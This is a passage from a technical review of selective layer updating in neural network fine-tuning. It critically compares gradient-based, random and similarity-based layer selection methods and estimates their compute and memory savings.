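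The network then had to tell five new classes apart after seeing one example of each. On the chip, it reached 93.3% accuracy for pairs of digits, 91.3% for pairs of sign-language letters and 97.1% for gestures. In simulations of the chip, the triggered rule scored within 0.6 points of ordinary learning under the same limits on precision. Learning one example took 11 to 26 milliseconds. The reported energy of 9 to 23 millijoules per example is harder to rely on, because it is more than fifty times what the chip would consume in that time at its reported total power of about 16 milliwatts.

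Error-triggered learning reduces the number of weight writes but saves little else, because the chip still has to compute every neuron's error to check whether it exceeds the threshold.

### Surprise as a switch for learning

Prediction errors can also determine when a whole network should be updated, on the idea that it has nothing to learn when predictions are accurate. Most recent work on this consists of small simulations.

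Smith, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *From Local Learning to Global Prediction Through Layered Surprise Cascades*, train each layer on its own activity. The network receives an image at the bottom and a label at the top, and each layer learns to have low activity when the two match and high activity when they don't. One signal shared by all layers indicates whether the label was right. For a matching pair, a layer with activity x and threshold θ has the loss log(1 + e^(‖x‖² − θ)), and for a mismatched pair the sign of the exponent flips. With both kinds of pair, updates shrink where a layer already responds correctly but never reach zero. For a matching pair, the size of the update is proportional to 1/(1 + e^(θ − ‖x‖²)), so a layer whose squared activity is 3 above the threshold learns at 95% of full strength, and one that is 3 below learns at 5%.

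With five layers of 700 neurons, the network reached 95% on MNIST, while Mohammadi and Ororbia reached 98% using backpropagation with four layers of 128. To classify an image, the network has to try all ten labels and pick the one that causes the least activity. The most interesting result is that the difference between right and wrong labels appeared in the lower layers first, even though the label enters at the top. Errors spread in the opposite order in a predictive coding network.

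*Internally triggered retrospective learning in neural networks* (Tozzi, 2026) describes a network with 12 inputs and 8 internal units that tries to predict its own next state and changes its weights only when its prediction error is unusually high. Each connection keeps a fading record of how often its two ends were active together. When the error exceeds its recent mean by 2.2 standard deviations, the network uses these records to change the weights all at once. It then cannot learn again for at least 7.5 seconds.

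In 180 seconds of artificial input, this happened 19 times. The enforced wait between events allowed at most about 24, and the gaps ranged from 7.5 to 12.1 seconds, so the wait may explain much of the spacing. Tozzi reports that the events clustered around disturbances in the input, but gives no measure of whether the network improved at anything, so the experiment shows only that such a rule can run.

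In the strongest test, Sawada and Tani (2026, *Free-Energy-Gated Plasticity*) taught a two-armed humanoid robot three repeating arm movements while a person guided its arms. A small recurrent network, which carries information from one moment to the next, learned during the session from the last 500 observations. Learning a new movement this way tends to erase the earlier ones.

Their method computes the network's free energy, which combines its prediction error with a penalty for changing its internal state too far from what it expected. It multiplies the learning rate by

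g = 1/(1 + e^(−(s − λ)/T)),

where s is the logarithm of the free energy, λ here is a threshold and T a constant that sets how sharply the gate opens. With λ = −8 and T = 0.1, a value of −7.8 gives 88% of the normal learning rate and −8.2 gives 12%. The gate scales Adam's step directly, since Adam would largely cancel a scaling of the gradient. A single threshold made the gate flicker, crossing it 718 times per session on average. Sawada and Tani therefore used one threshold of −7 for opening the gate and another of −9 for closing it, which reduced the switches to 54.

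The experiments compared the gate with several controls on recorded movements, over 50 sessions per condition. Coverage is the share of the session during which the network, running by itself, produced all three movements. Retention is how often it still produced a movement that had been absent from the last 500 observations.

| Learning rate | Coverage | Retention |
|---|---|---|
| Gated by free energy | 45.9% | 23.1% |
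| Constant | 18.9% | 0.0% |
| Constant, at the gate's average | 12.5% | 0.2% |
| The gate's values in shuffled order | 21.3% | 0.5% |
| The gate's values shifted by half a session | 17.1% | 2.2% |

The shuffled control used the same learning rates as the gate but at different times, so the benefit came from learning at the right moments. Few studies of layer selection have a control this good. However, Sawada and Tani chose the thresholds on the same ten recorded sequences they used for the comparison, and a neighbouring setting of −8 and −7 gave only 26.3% coverage and 19.4% retention. Even with the better setting, the network lost an absent movement more than three quarters of the time. In four live five-minute sessions, the robot's network learned all three movements from random starting weights.

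This gate protects what the network has learned, but it opens or closes for all the weights at once, so it doesn't indicate which layer should change. It also saves no computation, because the program computes all the gradients either way.

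## Does a large gradient mark a layer worth updating?

Greedy selection, gradient-weighted sampling and most probes share the premise that a layer with a larger gradient gains more from an update. This holds for one small step of plain gradient descent, where updating a layer lowers the loss by about η‖g‖². But selective methods use the gradient to decide what to train for the next 25 steps, the next epoch or the whole run. They also tend to treat a large gradient as a sign that a layer still has something to learn.

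### The same network with a different ranking

Moving scale from one layer of a network to another can change the gradients without changing what the network computes. The three-weight chain has weights (2, 1, 0.5) and gradients of −1, −2 and −4. Halving w2 and doubling w3 gives weights (2, 0.5, 1). The output is the same for every input and the loss is still 2, but the gradients are now −1, −4 and −2.

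| Score (size only) | w1 | w2 | w3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, before | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Gradient, after | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Relative gradient norm, before | 0.5 | 2 | 8 |
| Relative gradient norm, after | 0.5 | 8 | 2 |
| Gradient times weight, before and after | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Dividing the gradient by the size of the weight makes the problem worse. The ratio of w3's raw gradient to w2's changes from 2 to 1/2, while the ratio of their relative gradient norms changes from 4 to 1/4. Multiplying the gradient by the weight removes the problem but leaves no ranking. Because the output is proportional to each weight, the product equals the output error times the output, −2 · 1, for all three weights.

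The gradient still predicts the next step correctly. With a learning rate of 0.1, changing w2 alone now lowers the loss to 0.72 and changing w3 alone lowers it to 1.62, the reverse of the order in the original chain. But the two versions compute exactly the same function, so the ranking can't show which layer has more left to learn.

In large networks with ReLU activations, which set negative numbers to zero, doubling one layer's weights and biases and halving the next layer's weights leaves the output unchanged. Where a normalization step rescales a layer's output, doubling that layer's weights alone also leaves the output unchanged. It halves the layer's gradient and cuts its relative gradient norm (the gradient norm divided by the weight norm) to a quarter. A ranking of layers by gradient size therefore partly reflects how earlier training happened to spread scale across them.

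### Layer rankings that hold across tasks

If architecture and earlier training determine much of the ranking, it should be similar across new tasks. Quélennec and colleagues tested this on MobileNetV2, MCUNet and ProxylessNAS, three small image networks for phones and microcontrollers. They fine-tuned each on seven datasets with three random seeds.

They score each input channel of a layer by taking the gradient norm of all the weights that read that channel and dividing it by the memory needed to update them, which covers both the weights and the stored input. A layer's score, called the memory-weighted gradient norm in this section, is the sum of its channels' scores.

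For each run, they summed each layer's score over all epochs. They then compared the 21 runs in pairs with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated. For MobileNetV2, the correlation never fell below 0.8, even between the least similar datasets. The other two networks and three transformers gave similar results.

The paper's explanation is less well supported than the measurement. The main text says that the first layer of each residual block has the largest gradient, but the appendix derives the opposite order, with gradients growing towards the last layer of the block when the weights and activations have norms below 1. In MobileNetV2, the last two of the three layers in blocks near the output had the highest memory-weighted scores.

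Quélennec and colleagues conclude that the important channels within a layer depend on the task. They ran a t-test between the channel scores of each pair of runs and got p-values of practically zero when the datasets differed. But a t-test compares averages, so if one dataset produced larger gradients everywhere, the test would find a difference even if the channels ranked in the same order. A rank correlation, which they used for layers, would have been a better test.

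### Random channels against the largest gradients

These findings led to a method called TraDy. It fixes in advance a set of high-scoring layers that together hold 97% of the network's total score (35 layers in MobileNetV2). At the start of each epoch, it draws channels from those layers uniformly at random until the memory budget is full.

The greedy control computes the full gradient before each epoch and selects the channels with the highest memory-weighted gradient norm. This is impractical on a small device, and Quélennec and colleagues expected it to be an upper bound for the other rules. A second control selects channels at random from the whole network. The table shows accuracy averaged over the datasets and memory budgets, with three budgets for each image network and four for each transformer. SwinT is a vision transformer, and BERT and RoBERTa are language models.

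| Model | Random, whole network | Greedy | Random, top layers (TraDy) | Full update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 74.9% | 75.2% | 75.5% | 77.6% |
| MCUNet | 78.1% | 78.0% | 78.4% | 80.0% |
| ProxylessNAS | 76.4% | 76.7% | 76.9% | 79.3% |
| SwinT | 87.1% | 87.8% | 87.5% | 88.5% |
| BERT | 77.5% | 80.1% | 77.8% | 81.7% |
| RoBERTa | 82.5% | 86.3% | 82.9% | 87.3% |

On the image networks, TraDy beat greedy choice at all nine combinations of network and budget, by 0.20 to 0.44 points. Quélennec and colleagues suggest that greedy choice may leave channels with smaller but useful gradients frozen for the whole run, and that following the steepest slope may lead to a poor local minimum. The second explanation is hard to reconcile with their results, because full updates also follow the steepest slope and scored 2 points higher.

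Choosing channels by gradient seems more likely to help when the choice is permanent. On MobileNetV2, training the same channels throughout gave 74.6% accuracy when they were the ones with the highest gradient scores, and 74.4% when they were random channels from the top layers. Choosing new random channels from the whole network each epoch gave 74.9%. So the gradient helped a little, but updating more channels over the course of training helped more.

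The greedy control may also be weaker than necessary. The estimated drop in loss from a channel is proportional to its squared gradient norm, so the best way to use a memory budget is to rank channels by squared norm divided by memory. TraDy's score divides the norm by memory without squaring it. Suppose channel A has a gradient norm of 4 and needs 4 units of memory, while each channel of type B has a norm of 1 and needs half a unit. The score is 1 for A and 2 for B, so the greedy rule fills a budget of 4 units with eight channels of type B. Their squared norms add up to 8, whereas channel A alone would give 16 for the same memory.

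A side experiment on CIFAR-10 supports the same conclusion. When training was restricted to between 20 and 40 of MobileNetV2's top layers, choosing the channels with the largest raw gradient norms beat both random choice and the memory-weighted rule. The memory-weighted score was better at finding channels to leave out. Freezing every channel whose score fell below a threshold could cut total training memory by more than half with no loss of accuracy, whereas applying a threshold to the raw norm lowered accuracy as soon as it saved any memory.

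On the transformers, greedy choice did better, by more than 2 points on BERT and more than 3 on RoBERTa. Much of the RoBERTa gap comes from RTE, a small test of whether one sentence follows from another. At the smallest budget, under 0.1% of the memory for a full update, greedy choice scored 76% on RTE and TraDy 57%, where guessing gives about 50%. A random draw that small may contain too few of the channels that matter. The SwinT comparison is less reliable because, at the two larger budgets, six of the seven results for TraDy are identical to those for random choice over the whole network, including the standard deviations, which looks like a copying error.

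Velocity, the change in a neuron's outputs between epochs, beat TraDy on the image networks in five of six comparisons at the two larger budgets. However, its budget counted only the weights, not the stored activations, so velocity could use more memory.

### Does importance change with the task?

Tian and colleagues found the opposite in the language model TinyLlama, where the important layers differed between tasks and stages of training, and they built GRASS on that finding. The two results conflict less than they seem to because the scores measure different things.

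TraDy divides gradients by a memory requirement that depends only on the architecture and varies greatly between layers. If one layer needs a hundred times as much memory per channel as another, its gradients have to be a hundred times larger to get the same score, so a change of task would need a very large effect on the gradients to reverse the layers' order. GRASS divides by the number of weights. TinyLlama's blocks all have the same shape, so their scores differ only if their gradients do.

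The scores also cover different stretches of time. TraDy's correlations use totals over a whole run, while GRASS keeps a moving average that favours recent steps. Suppose layer A scores 5 in the first half of training and 1 in the second, while layer B scores 1 and then 3. Layer A has the larger total, 6 against 4, but B's score is three times as large in the second half. Stable totals are therefore no evidence for Quélennec and colleagues' further claim that the ranking holds from one epoch to the next. Gradients generally shrink during fine-tuning, so the early epochs also count for more in the total.

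Individual layers can change rank even when the rank correlation is high. If the top-ranked layer of ten drops to sixth place and the next five each move up by one, Spearman's correlation is still 0.82. That change would affect a method that trains only two or three layers at a time, but would hardly affect TraDy, which samples from 35 layers.

Two other studies fall between these positions. *Where to Adapt Matters* measured layer sensitivity in three Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and found a similar curve for mathematics and programming, with sensitivity high in the early layers, lower in the middle and higher again at the end. *Mechanistic Insights into LoRA* compared the seven most important of the 24 layers in Qwen2.5-0.5B across Chinese instructions, English instructions, code and dialogue. The overlap between two sets, measured as the number of shared layers divided by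 the number in either set, averaged 39.5%.

This overlap amounts to about four shared layers out of seven. The paper treats it as limited, but two random sets of seven would overlap by only about 17%. The first three layers were in all four sets. Some of the disagreement may also be noise, because repeating the paper's later selection procedure on a new sample of 30 inputs from the same kind of text gave sets that overlapped by 65 to 75% in four models. The result is consistent with a common core of early layers plus a few that depend on the task.

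### Ratios, entropy and a missing control

Kang, Avestimehr and colleagues (2025), in *GEM*, apply the idea of a relative gradient to single weights. They score each weight by |g/w| and train 0.1% of a language model's weights, which they select before fine-tuning starts. To decide how many weights each layer gets, they multiply two numbers:

- the norm of the layer's ratios, which is large when the layer as a whole has a strong signal;
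- the entropy of those ratios, −Σ p log p, where p is each weight's share of the layer's total. It is large when the signal is spread over many weights.

For example, a layer of four weights with equal shares has an entropy of 1.39. In a second layer, where one weight holds 97% of the total and the others 1% each, the entropy is 0.17. If the two layers had equal norms, the first would get about eight times as many trainable weights as the second. The reasoning is that when a layer's signal is concentrated in a few weights, only those need training.

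The ablation compares four ways of dividing the weights among layers, on three models and two tasks (judging the sentiment of film reviews and answering questions about a text). The ablation has no random control, but the main experiment has one with the same 0.1% budget. The table includes that control alongside the ablation results and averages each method's six scores.

| How the 0.1% of weights were selected | Average score |
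|---|---|
| By ratio, equal numbers in every layer | 83.2 |
| By ratio, layers weighted by norm | 84.1 |
| By ratio, layers weighted by entropy | 83.6 |
| By ratio, layers weighted by both (GEM) | 85.7 |
| By raw gradient, equal numbers in every layer | 84.2 |
| At random, equal numbers in every layer | 85.0 |
| Full update | 85.2 |

The norm looks useful compared with other versions of the same method, since using it to set how many weights to update in each layer beat updating equal numbers in five of the six tests. But choosing weights by ratio was worse than choosing them at random in all six tests when every layer had equal numbers, and still worse in five when the norm was added. Only the full combination won all six, by 0.64 points on average. That margin is small given that the paper reports 94.84% in one table and 93.84% in another for what appears to be the same model, task and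 method.

Over all seven tasks in the main comparison, training the weights with the largest raw gradients scored lower than training randomly chosen weights on each of the three models. The differences were 1.9, 3.6 and 0.8 points, averaged over three seeds.

The ratio may be weak because it can be large for weights close to zero even when their gradients are small. A weight of 0.001 with a gradient of 0.01 has a ratio of 10, while a weight of 0.5 with a gradient of 1 has a ratio of 2. Under plain gradient descent, updating the second weight would lower the loss ten thousand times as much. But in one test, with a 125-million-parameter model on a single task, Kang and colleagues found that the ratio gave the largest estimated fall in loss of the four rules they tried. The control results suggest that this didn't carry over to accuracy in general.

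### Sensitivity without a backward pass

The empirical Fisher score is closely related to the gradient norm. Each training example gives a slope of the log-probability of the correct answer with respect to each weight. A layer's score is the average of the squares of these slopes over all examples and all the weights in the layer.

The Fisher score squares each example's gradient before averaging, so it can be high when the batch gradient is zero. If a weight has a gradient of 3 on one example and −3 on another, the batch gradient is zero and the Fisher score is 9. The model's answers depend strongly on this weight, but the two examples pull it in opposite directions, so training would barely change it. A high score therefore shows that the model is sensitive to a weight, but the weight may not need to change.

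*Where to Adapt Matters* proposes a stand-in for the Fisher score that needs only a forward pass, the cosine similarity between a block's input and output at the last token of a text. Because of the residual connection, a block that adds little has a similarity close to 1. Across four models and two tasks, the rank correlation between similarity and Fisher score was between −0.76 and −0.91, so blocks that change their input more tend to have higher Fisher scores.

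The paper also proves that the Fisher score is at least A·(1 − s), where s is the similarity. A differs between layers because it depends on the number and size of the layer's weights, among other things. A lower similarity raises the bound for a given layer, but the theorem alone is not enough to rank layers by Fisher score.

The method trains LoRA matrices only in the blocks with low similarity, and its main benefit was preserving what the model already knew. For the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, fine-tuning on mathematics with LoRA in every block raised the average mathematics score from 55.0% to 65.8% but cut the commonsense score from 59.1% to 43.8%. With LoRA only in the selected blocks, the scores were 66.9% and 58.1%. The 1-billion-parameter model gained only 0.4 points on mathematics and 6 points on commonsense questions over ordinary LoRA. The case for similarity as a general signal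 is weaker, since neither it nor the gradient norm was consistently better in Liu and Litman's comparison of scores for recognizing text revisions.

### Switching layers off to see what changes

A gradient describes the effect of a tiny change in a layer. Interpretability researchers can instead make a large change and observe the result. In path patching, they replace one component's output with its output from another run and measure how much the model's prediction changes. *Mechanistic Insights into LoRA* used this approach to find which layers carry the effect of LoRA training.

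Patching requires a model that has already been trained, so the paper's selection method uses a simpler version on the original model to choose which layers to train. In each block, it sets the outputs of the two main parts, attention and the MLP, to zero one at a time and records the change in the probability of the model's top prediction. If that probability is 0.8 normally, 0.5 without attention and 0.75 without the MLP, the block scores 0.3 + 0.05 = 0.35. Averaging the scores over 30 inputs takes about a minute or less. These scores correlated at 0.63 to 0.89 with the contributions measured by patching after training.

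Training LoRA in the 8 highest-scoring blocks of the 28-block Qwen2.5-1.5B averaged 59.1% on eight commonsense tests, compared with 56.9% for LoRA in every block. The advantage disappeared in larger models. Both methods averaged 82.5% at 8 billion parameters, and at 32 billion the selected blocks averaged 87.1% and all blocks averaged 87.3%. All these results come from one random seed.

Training 12 of 36 blocks chosen by their scores gave a perplexity of about 12.3, compared with 16.4 for random choice. Without using the scores, training the first 12 blocks gave about 14.0, and training the last 12 gave about 15.0. Training the early blocks therefore gave more than half of the advantage over random choice. The scores can explain the rest, unless it is an accident of the particular random draw.

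Switching a block off measures how much the model relies on it, but an essential block can already be correct. The early blocks will tend to score highly whether or not the new task requires changing them, because everything later depends on them.

### Why gradients fail at pruning

The worst failure of a gradient score comes from pruning, which permanently sets some of a trained model's weights to zero. *PALS* (Jamshidi and Shvets, 2026) removed half the weights of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 without retraining. It let the share removed from each layer vary between 45% and 55% and tried several scores for deciding which layers should lose less. The table gives perplexity, where lower is better, and the unpruned model scored 5.33.

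| How the method set each layer's share | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 47.32 |
| Gradient times weight | 38.61 |
| At random | 24.37 |
| The same 50% for every layer | 12.92 |
| Size of the layer's largest activations | 10.96 |

Both gradient scores did worse than random. These results are single runs, and a separate table gives 45.23 for the gradient norm, but the gaps are too large for either to matter much. A more serious concern is that the printed formula may be wrong. Jamshidi and Shvets state that layers with high scores should lose fewer weights, but the formula adds the score to the share removed, so those layers would lose more. If the code for the gradient version followed the formula, it removed more weights from the layers it was supposed to protect.

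They offer two explanations, which they call speculative. A small gradient may mean that a layer has finished learning, in which case a gradient rule would heavily prune layers that work well. A gradient also describes the effect of tiny changes, whereas pruning removes half a layer at once.

A trained version of the three-weight chain shows both effects. With weights of (2, 1, 1.5), the output is exactly 3 and every gradient is zero, so no weight needs to change. Setting any one of the weights to zero raises the loss from 0 to 4.5, an effect the gradients don't measure.

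Little of this counts against using gradients to choose which layers to update. A small gradient can mean that a layer has finished learning, which makes it a bad layer to prune but a good one to freeze. The gap between tiny and large changes does carry over in part, because fine-tuning takes thousands of steps and a gradient measured before the first one applies only near the starting weights. The failure is also a reason to be careful with the word "importance", which papers on layer selection use for how much a model relies on a layer, how sensitive its answers are to the weights, and how much an update would help. The gradient norm bears directly only on the last of these, and only for small updates.

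### What a decisive experiment would need

None of these studies compares choosing layers by gradient with choosing them at random under equal conditions, across several tasks and enough random seeds. Random choice had the lowest loss in Park and colleagues' comparison for LCSB, but they used one small model and one seed.

A fair test would fix the number of trainable weights, since large layers often score highly and a rule that picks them trains more of the network. All the rules would switch layers equally often, because frequent switching lowered accuracy in GRASS. Each would also need its own search for the best learning rate. Besides full updates, the test would include at least these rules:

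- the layers with the largest gradient norms;
- the layers with the smallest;
- random layers, redrawn on the same schedule;
- the gradient-based probabilities assigned to the wrong layers, which keeps the draws equally concentrated but removes the information;
- a fixed group, such as the first few layers, to catch rules that only rediscover a good position.

The number of seeds needed to compare two rules depends on the size of the difference between them. TraDy's lead over greedy choice was about 0.3 points, and accuracy in those experiments often varied by about that much between seeds. Detecting such a difference with 80% probability takes about 16 runs of each rule on a single task. A comparison with three seeds, the usual number, can reliably detect only much larger differences.

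In small networks, every possible choice of layers can be tested. Pasichnyk retrained with each of the 35 ways to choose three layer groups out of seven. The gradient-based choice ranked 11th, which gives an exact p-value of 11/35, or 0.31. He recommends publishing the full set of results alongside any claim about layer selection. A single ranking is a weak test, because only first place out of 35 would have given a p-value below 0.05. Repeating the comparison on several tasks would fix that, ideally including one like Lee and colleagues' experiment with noise in a single block, where the right answer is known in advance.

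The most informative control is to update the layers with the smallest gradients. If they do worse than random layers and the layers with the largest gradients do better, the whole ranking is useful. If the smallest-gradient layers do worse but the largest-gradient layers only match random choice, as the results of Pasichnyk suggest, gradients are useful for deciding which layers to freeze, and choosing randomly among the rest would work as well as any more elaborate method.

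## How much compute and memory selective updates save

Training only some layers saves nothing unless the training program can skip work for the others. A linear layer normally takes three matrix products per training step, and freezing it removes the one that computes the weight gradient. Freezing also removes the product that passes the error signal back, but only if no earlier layer is being trained.

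### Counting the products

Take a network of 24 equal linear layers, of which 12 train. A full update takes 24 · 3 = 72 products.

| Frozen layers | Forward | Error signal | Weight gradients | Total | Speed-up | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 24 | 24 | 72 | 1 | – |
| 12, scattered | 24 | 24 | 12 | 60 | 1.2× | 1.5× |
| The first 12 | 24 | 12 | 12 | 48 | 1.5× | 3× |
| Any 12, detached | 24 | 12 | 12 | 48 | 1.5× | 3× |

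If the first 12 layers are frozen, the backward pass can stop at layer 13, but if the frozen layers are scattered, the error signal still has to pass through them to reach the trainable layers below. Detaching a layer saves the same amount wherever it is, but the layers below it then learn from an approximate error signal.

When a share s of the layers trains, the speed-up is 3/(2 + s) for scattered layers and 3/(1 + 2s) in the other two cases. As s approaches 0, these approach ceilings of 1.5 and 3. With scattered layers, the program must still compute all the forward and error-signal products, which are 48 of the 72. In the other cases it must compute only the 24 forward products, so it can exceed the ceiling of 3 only by skipping some of them, for example by storing the outputs of frozen early layers.

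The maximum speed-up of 1.5 assumes that some trainable layer is close to the input. If a program picks 2 of the 24 layers at random, the lower of the two is on average about layer 8. The backward pass can stop there, which raises the average speed-up to about 1.7. With 12 random layers, the lowest is on average about layer 2, so stopping early saves almost no time.

With LoRA, the large weight matrices never need weight gradients, so a step takes only 48 matrix products if we ignore the small matrices. Freezing scattered layers then saves almost nothing. Freezing the first 12 layers or detaching any 12 leaves 36 products, which makes the step 1.33 times faster, out of a maximum possible speedup of 2 times.

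These counts agree well with earlier timings. LCSB, which detaches random layers during LoRA training, ran 1.35 times faster with half of the layers selected. Detaching 87.5% of the layers leaves 27 of the 48 products, a saving of 44%. Woo and colleagues measured a saving of about 44% with DropBP.

### The work of choosing

A program that ranks all the layers by gradient at every step has to compute all 72 products. Kumar and colleagues ranked blocks this way in their preliminary experiment, which still took about 15% less time than full updates. Since this method skips no products, the saving probably came from the optimizer, which reads and writes several numbers for every weight it updates.

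A probe limits this computation to the start of training. A 150-step probe on the 24-layer network takes 10,800 products. Training 12 scattered layers afterward saves 12 products per step, so it takes 900 steps to make up for the probe. Training 2 scattered layers saves 22 per step and takes about 490. Compared with choosing layers at random, the probe always adds computation, so it is only worthwhile if it produces a better model.

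Tian and colleagues timed GRASS's probe and the running average that updates its layer scores. Together they took 6.3% of the training time for the 1-billion-parameter TinyLlama, 2.4% for a 2-billion-parameter model and 2.0% for a 7-billion-parameter one. This decrease is odd, because a probe step runs the same passes as a training step, so both should slow down together as models grow. The running average took about half of the overhead, although it uses gradients that training has already computed. After the first pass through the data, AdaGradSelect avoids even the running average's overhead by relying on counts of past choices.

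Quélennec and colleagues object that computing a Fisher score for every channel takes more memory than computing the gradients themselves, which defeats the purpose on a small device. Kwon, Li and colleagues (2023) use a related score on such devices in *TinyTrain* and report no excessive memory use. Measuring it once for each new task took 20 to 35 seconds, or 3.4 to 3.8% of the training time. But their score multiplies each activation by its gradient, so the program has to store or recompute the activations of every candidate layer during the measurement, even if later steps don't need them.

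Some scores need no gradients. The similarity score in *Where to Adapt Matters* takes forward passes on 100 examples, and smaller samples gave nearly the same ranking. *Layer-wise LoRA fine-tuning* (Ogawa, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2026) uses a different similarity measure, which compares how examples relate to one another before and after a block. It applies LoRA to the half of the blocks that change these relations most. On a set of language-understanding tasks, the model DeBERTa averaged 88.2 with this selection and 88.5 with LoRA in every block. Choosing the same number of blocks by Fisher score gave only 80.8, although the two selection methods did about equally well on another model, RoBERTa.

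### Aletheia's timings

*Aletheia* provides the widest set of timings for choosing layers by gradient, with models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Its method has three steps:

1. Run five batches forward and backward, and add up each layer's gradient norm over them.
2. Select the half of the layers with the largest totals.
3. Train LoRA matrices in those layers only.

The probe measures eight layers at a time to limit memory, so a 32-layer model seems to need 20 passes instead of 5. Training runs for 200 steps of two batches each, or 400 passes, so the probe could add up to about 5% more passes. The reported overhead of under 2% seems low unless the probe used smaller batches.

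On ten models with three random seeds each, the method took 15.8 to 27.8% less time to run 200 steps than LoRA in every layer, with an average saving of 23.1%. It was faster in all 30 comparisons. The saving was smallest on the 72-billion-parameter model and largest on a 14-billion-parameter one.

*Aletheia* attributes the saving to skipping the adapter computation (the LoRA matrices) in unselected layers, but that computation involves too few multiplications to explain it. In a layer of width 4,096, LoRA matrices of rank 16 add about 1.2% to the multiplications of a training step, so removing them from half of the layers would save about 0.6%. The number of trainable parameters also fell by only 4 to 16%, so the selected layers must have had larger LoRA matrices than before. The saving more likely came from starting fewer small GPU operations, each of which has a fixed overhead. The backward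 pass may also have stopped early in models where none of the first layers was selected.

The paper also gave the method 250 steps instead of 200, to use up the time it had saved. The loss on held-out data was still higher than with LoRA in every layer:

| Model | LoRA in every layer, 200 steps | Aletheia, 250 steps | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.311 | 0.368 | +18% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.309 | 0.354 | +15% |
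| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.648 | 0.716 | +10% |

For the same training time, LoRA in every layer fitted the data better on all three models. The paper calls the gap slight and notes that test scores were about the same, but the tests were too small to detect a moderate drop in scores. They used 200 questions each from MMLU and GSM8K, plus 164 programming problems. For a score near 50% on 200 questions, the standard error is about 3.5 points, and the differences in the main results were no larger than that.

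Some of the MMLU scores also look wrong. The 70-billion-parameter Llama scored 22.7% before fine-tuning and after both kinds of fine-tuning, although guessing among four options gives 25%. The unchanged score is therefore not evidence that the model kept its knowledge.

The paper's main comparisons are all with LoRA in every layer. They don't include a run on randomly chosen layers, so it's unclear whether using gradients to choose layers helped, and any other choice of half the layers might have saved as much time. *Where to Adapt Matters* does include a random control. Its method, which doesn't use gradients, also cut training time for a 3-billion-parameter Llama from 1.7 hours to 1.2 and memory from 13.1 GB to 11.8 GB.

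### What training has to store

Selective updates often save more memory than time. Besides the weights, a training step stores layer inputs, weight gradients and the optimizer's running averages. Freezing a layer removes all three for that layer, even when the error signal still has to pass through it. A linear layer passes the error signal δ back by computing Wᵀδ, which doesn't use the layer's input, so the input doesn't have to be stored when the layer is frozen.

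Freezing saves mostly optimizer memory with short texts and small batches, and mostly activation memory with long texts and large batches. In a linear layer of width 4,096, for example, the weight gradient has 16.8 million entries and Adam's averages have 33.6 million, whatever the batch size. The layer's stored input has 4,096 numbers per token, so it is larger than the averages only when a step processes more than 8,192 tokens.

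Unlike weights, bias terms (the constants that a layer adds to its outputs) can be updated without storing the layer's input, because the gradient for a bias is the error signal itself.

Nonlinear functions between frozen layers can still take up memory, because the backward pass needs their stored inputs to compute their slopes. *Multi-modal On-Device Learning for Monocular Depth Estimation on Ultra-low-power MCUs* (2025) trains only one decoder block of a small network that estimates distances from a camera image. The activations and gradients of this block take 310 KB. The error signal crosses two frozen blocks to reach it, and storing the inputs of their nonlinear functions takes another 373 KB.

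Even so, training this block took 1.2 MB in total, 2.2 times less than a full update and 24% less than training only the last block, with the same accuracy. Training the final layers, the usual practice, didn't use the least memory because the last block has larger activations.

A method has to keep its peak memory low, because training fails if it runs out of memory even once. *RoSA* (2026) points out that FreezeOut begins with every layer trainable, so its peak memory is the same as for full fine-tuning. RoSA instead freezes a large group of early layers from the start and moves the trainable block over time.

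### Moving optimizer states to the CPU

If a method keeps changing its active layers, any layer may become active again, so the program also has to store the running averages for all layers or lose them. AdaGradSelect and GRASS keep these averages in the computer's main memory and copy them to the GPU when needed.

Kumar and colleagues give the GPU memory for the optimizer's averages as 2 · P · B, where P is the number of selected parameters and B is the bytes per number. Selecting 30% of the parameters reduces this by 70%, but the weights, gradients and activations still take up memory. If we ignore activations and store every number in the same format, full fine-tuning needs four numbers per parameter (weight, gradient and two averages). Removing 70% of the averages cuts the total by 35%, which matches the reduction Kumar and colleagues report.

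GRASS keeps the averages of only one active layer on the GPU at a time. It fetches the next layer's averages while the GPU is still computing, which made training 1.08 times faster than when copying and computing didn't overlap. The table shows peak memory for LLaMA2-7B with one text of 1,024 tokens.

| Method | Peak GPU memory |
|---|---|
| Full update | 51.3 GB |
| LoRA, rank 128 | 20.0 GB |
| LISA, two layers at a time | 20.7 GB |
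| LISA, four layers at a time | 22.3 GB |
| GRASS, two layers at a time | 19.1 GB |
| GRASS, four layers at a time | 19.2 GB |

Going from two active layers to four added 1.63 GB of memory for LISA and 0.14 GB for GRASS. GRASS can therefore train more layers at once with little extra memory, and its accuracy improved most in that setting.

The GRASS probe runs a full backward pass, and storing the model's weights and all its gradients in 16-bit format would take about 25 GB. Either the program discards each layer's gradient as soon as it has measured it, or the 19.1 GB figure leaves out the probe, but the GRASS figures don't show which.

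Copying also takes time. For the 3.8-billion-parameter model that Kumar and colleagues tested, the averages for 30% of the parameters take about 4.6 GB in 16-bit format. Their GPU's connection carries at most about 32 GB per second, so replacing the whole selection would take at least 0.14 seconds each way. Kumar and colleagues saw no noticeable slowdown, but warn that larger models or slower connections could cancel out the benefit.

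### Training in 256 KB

On microcontrollers, memory determines whether training is possible. In *On-Device Training Under 256KB Memory*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned small image networks on a chip with 320 KB of working memory. The standard PyTorch software needs 303 MB to train one of these networks on a single image, while their system needs 141 KB, more than 2,000 times less.

Most of this reduction comes from replacing general-purpose software with code compiled for one network. Selective updates cut the measured peak memory by a factor of 7 to 9. Reordering the operations, so that each gradient is immediately applied and discarded, cut it by a further factor of 2.4 to 3.2.

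Lin and colleagues choose what to update by measuring accuracy, not gradients. For a network with 43 layers and five possible shares of each layer, there are about 10³⁰ combinations, so they proceed as follows:

1. Measure how much accuracy improves when the biases of the last k layers train, for each k.
2. Measure the extra gain from also training the weights of one more layer, for each layer and several shares of its channels.
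3. Search for the combination with the largest total gain that fits the memory limit, on the assumption that the gains add up.

The schedule found for a 100 KB limit freezes the first 20 layers and trains the biases of the last 22, along with some or all of the weights in six layers. Four of those six are middle layers, which need the least memory because the early layers of an image network have large activations and the late layers have many weights.

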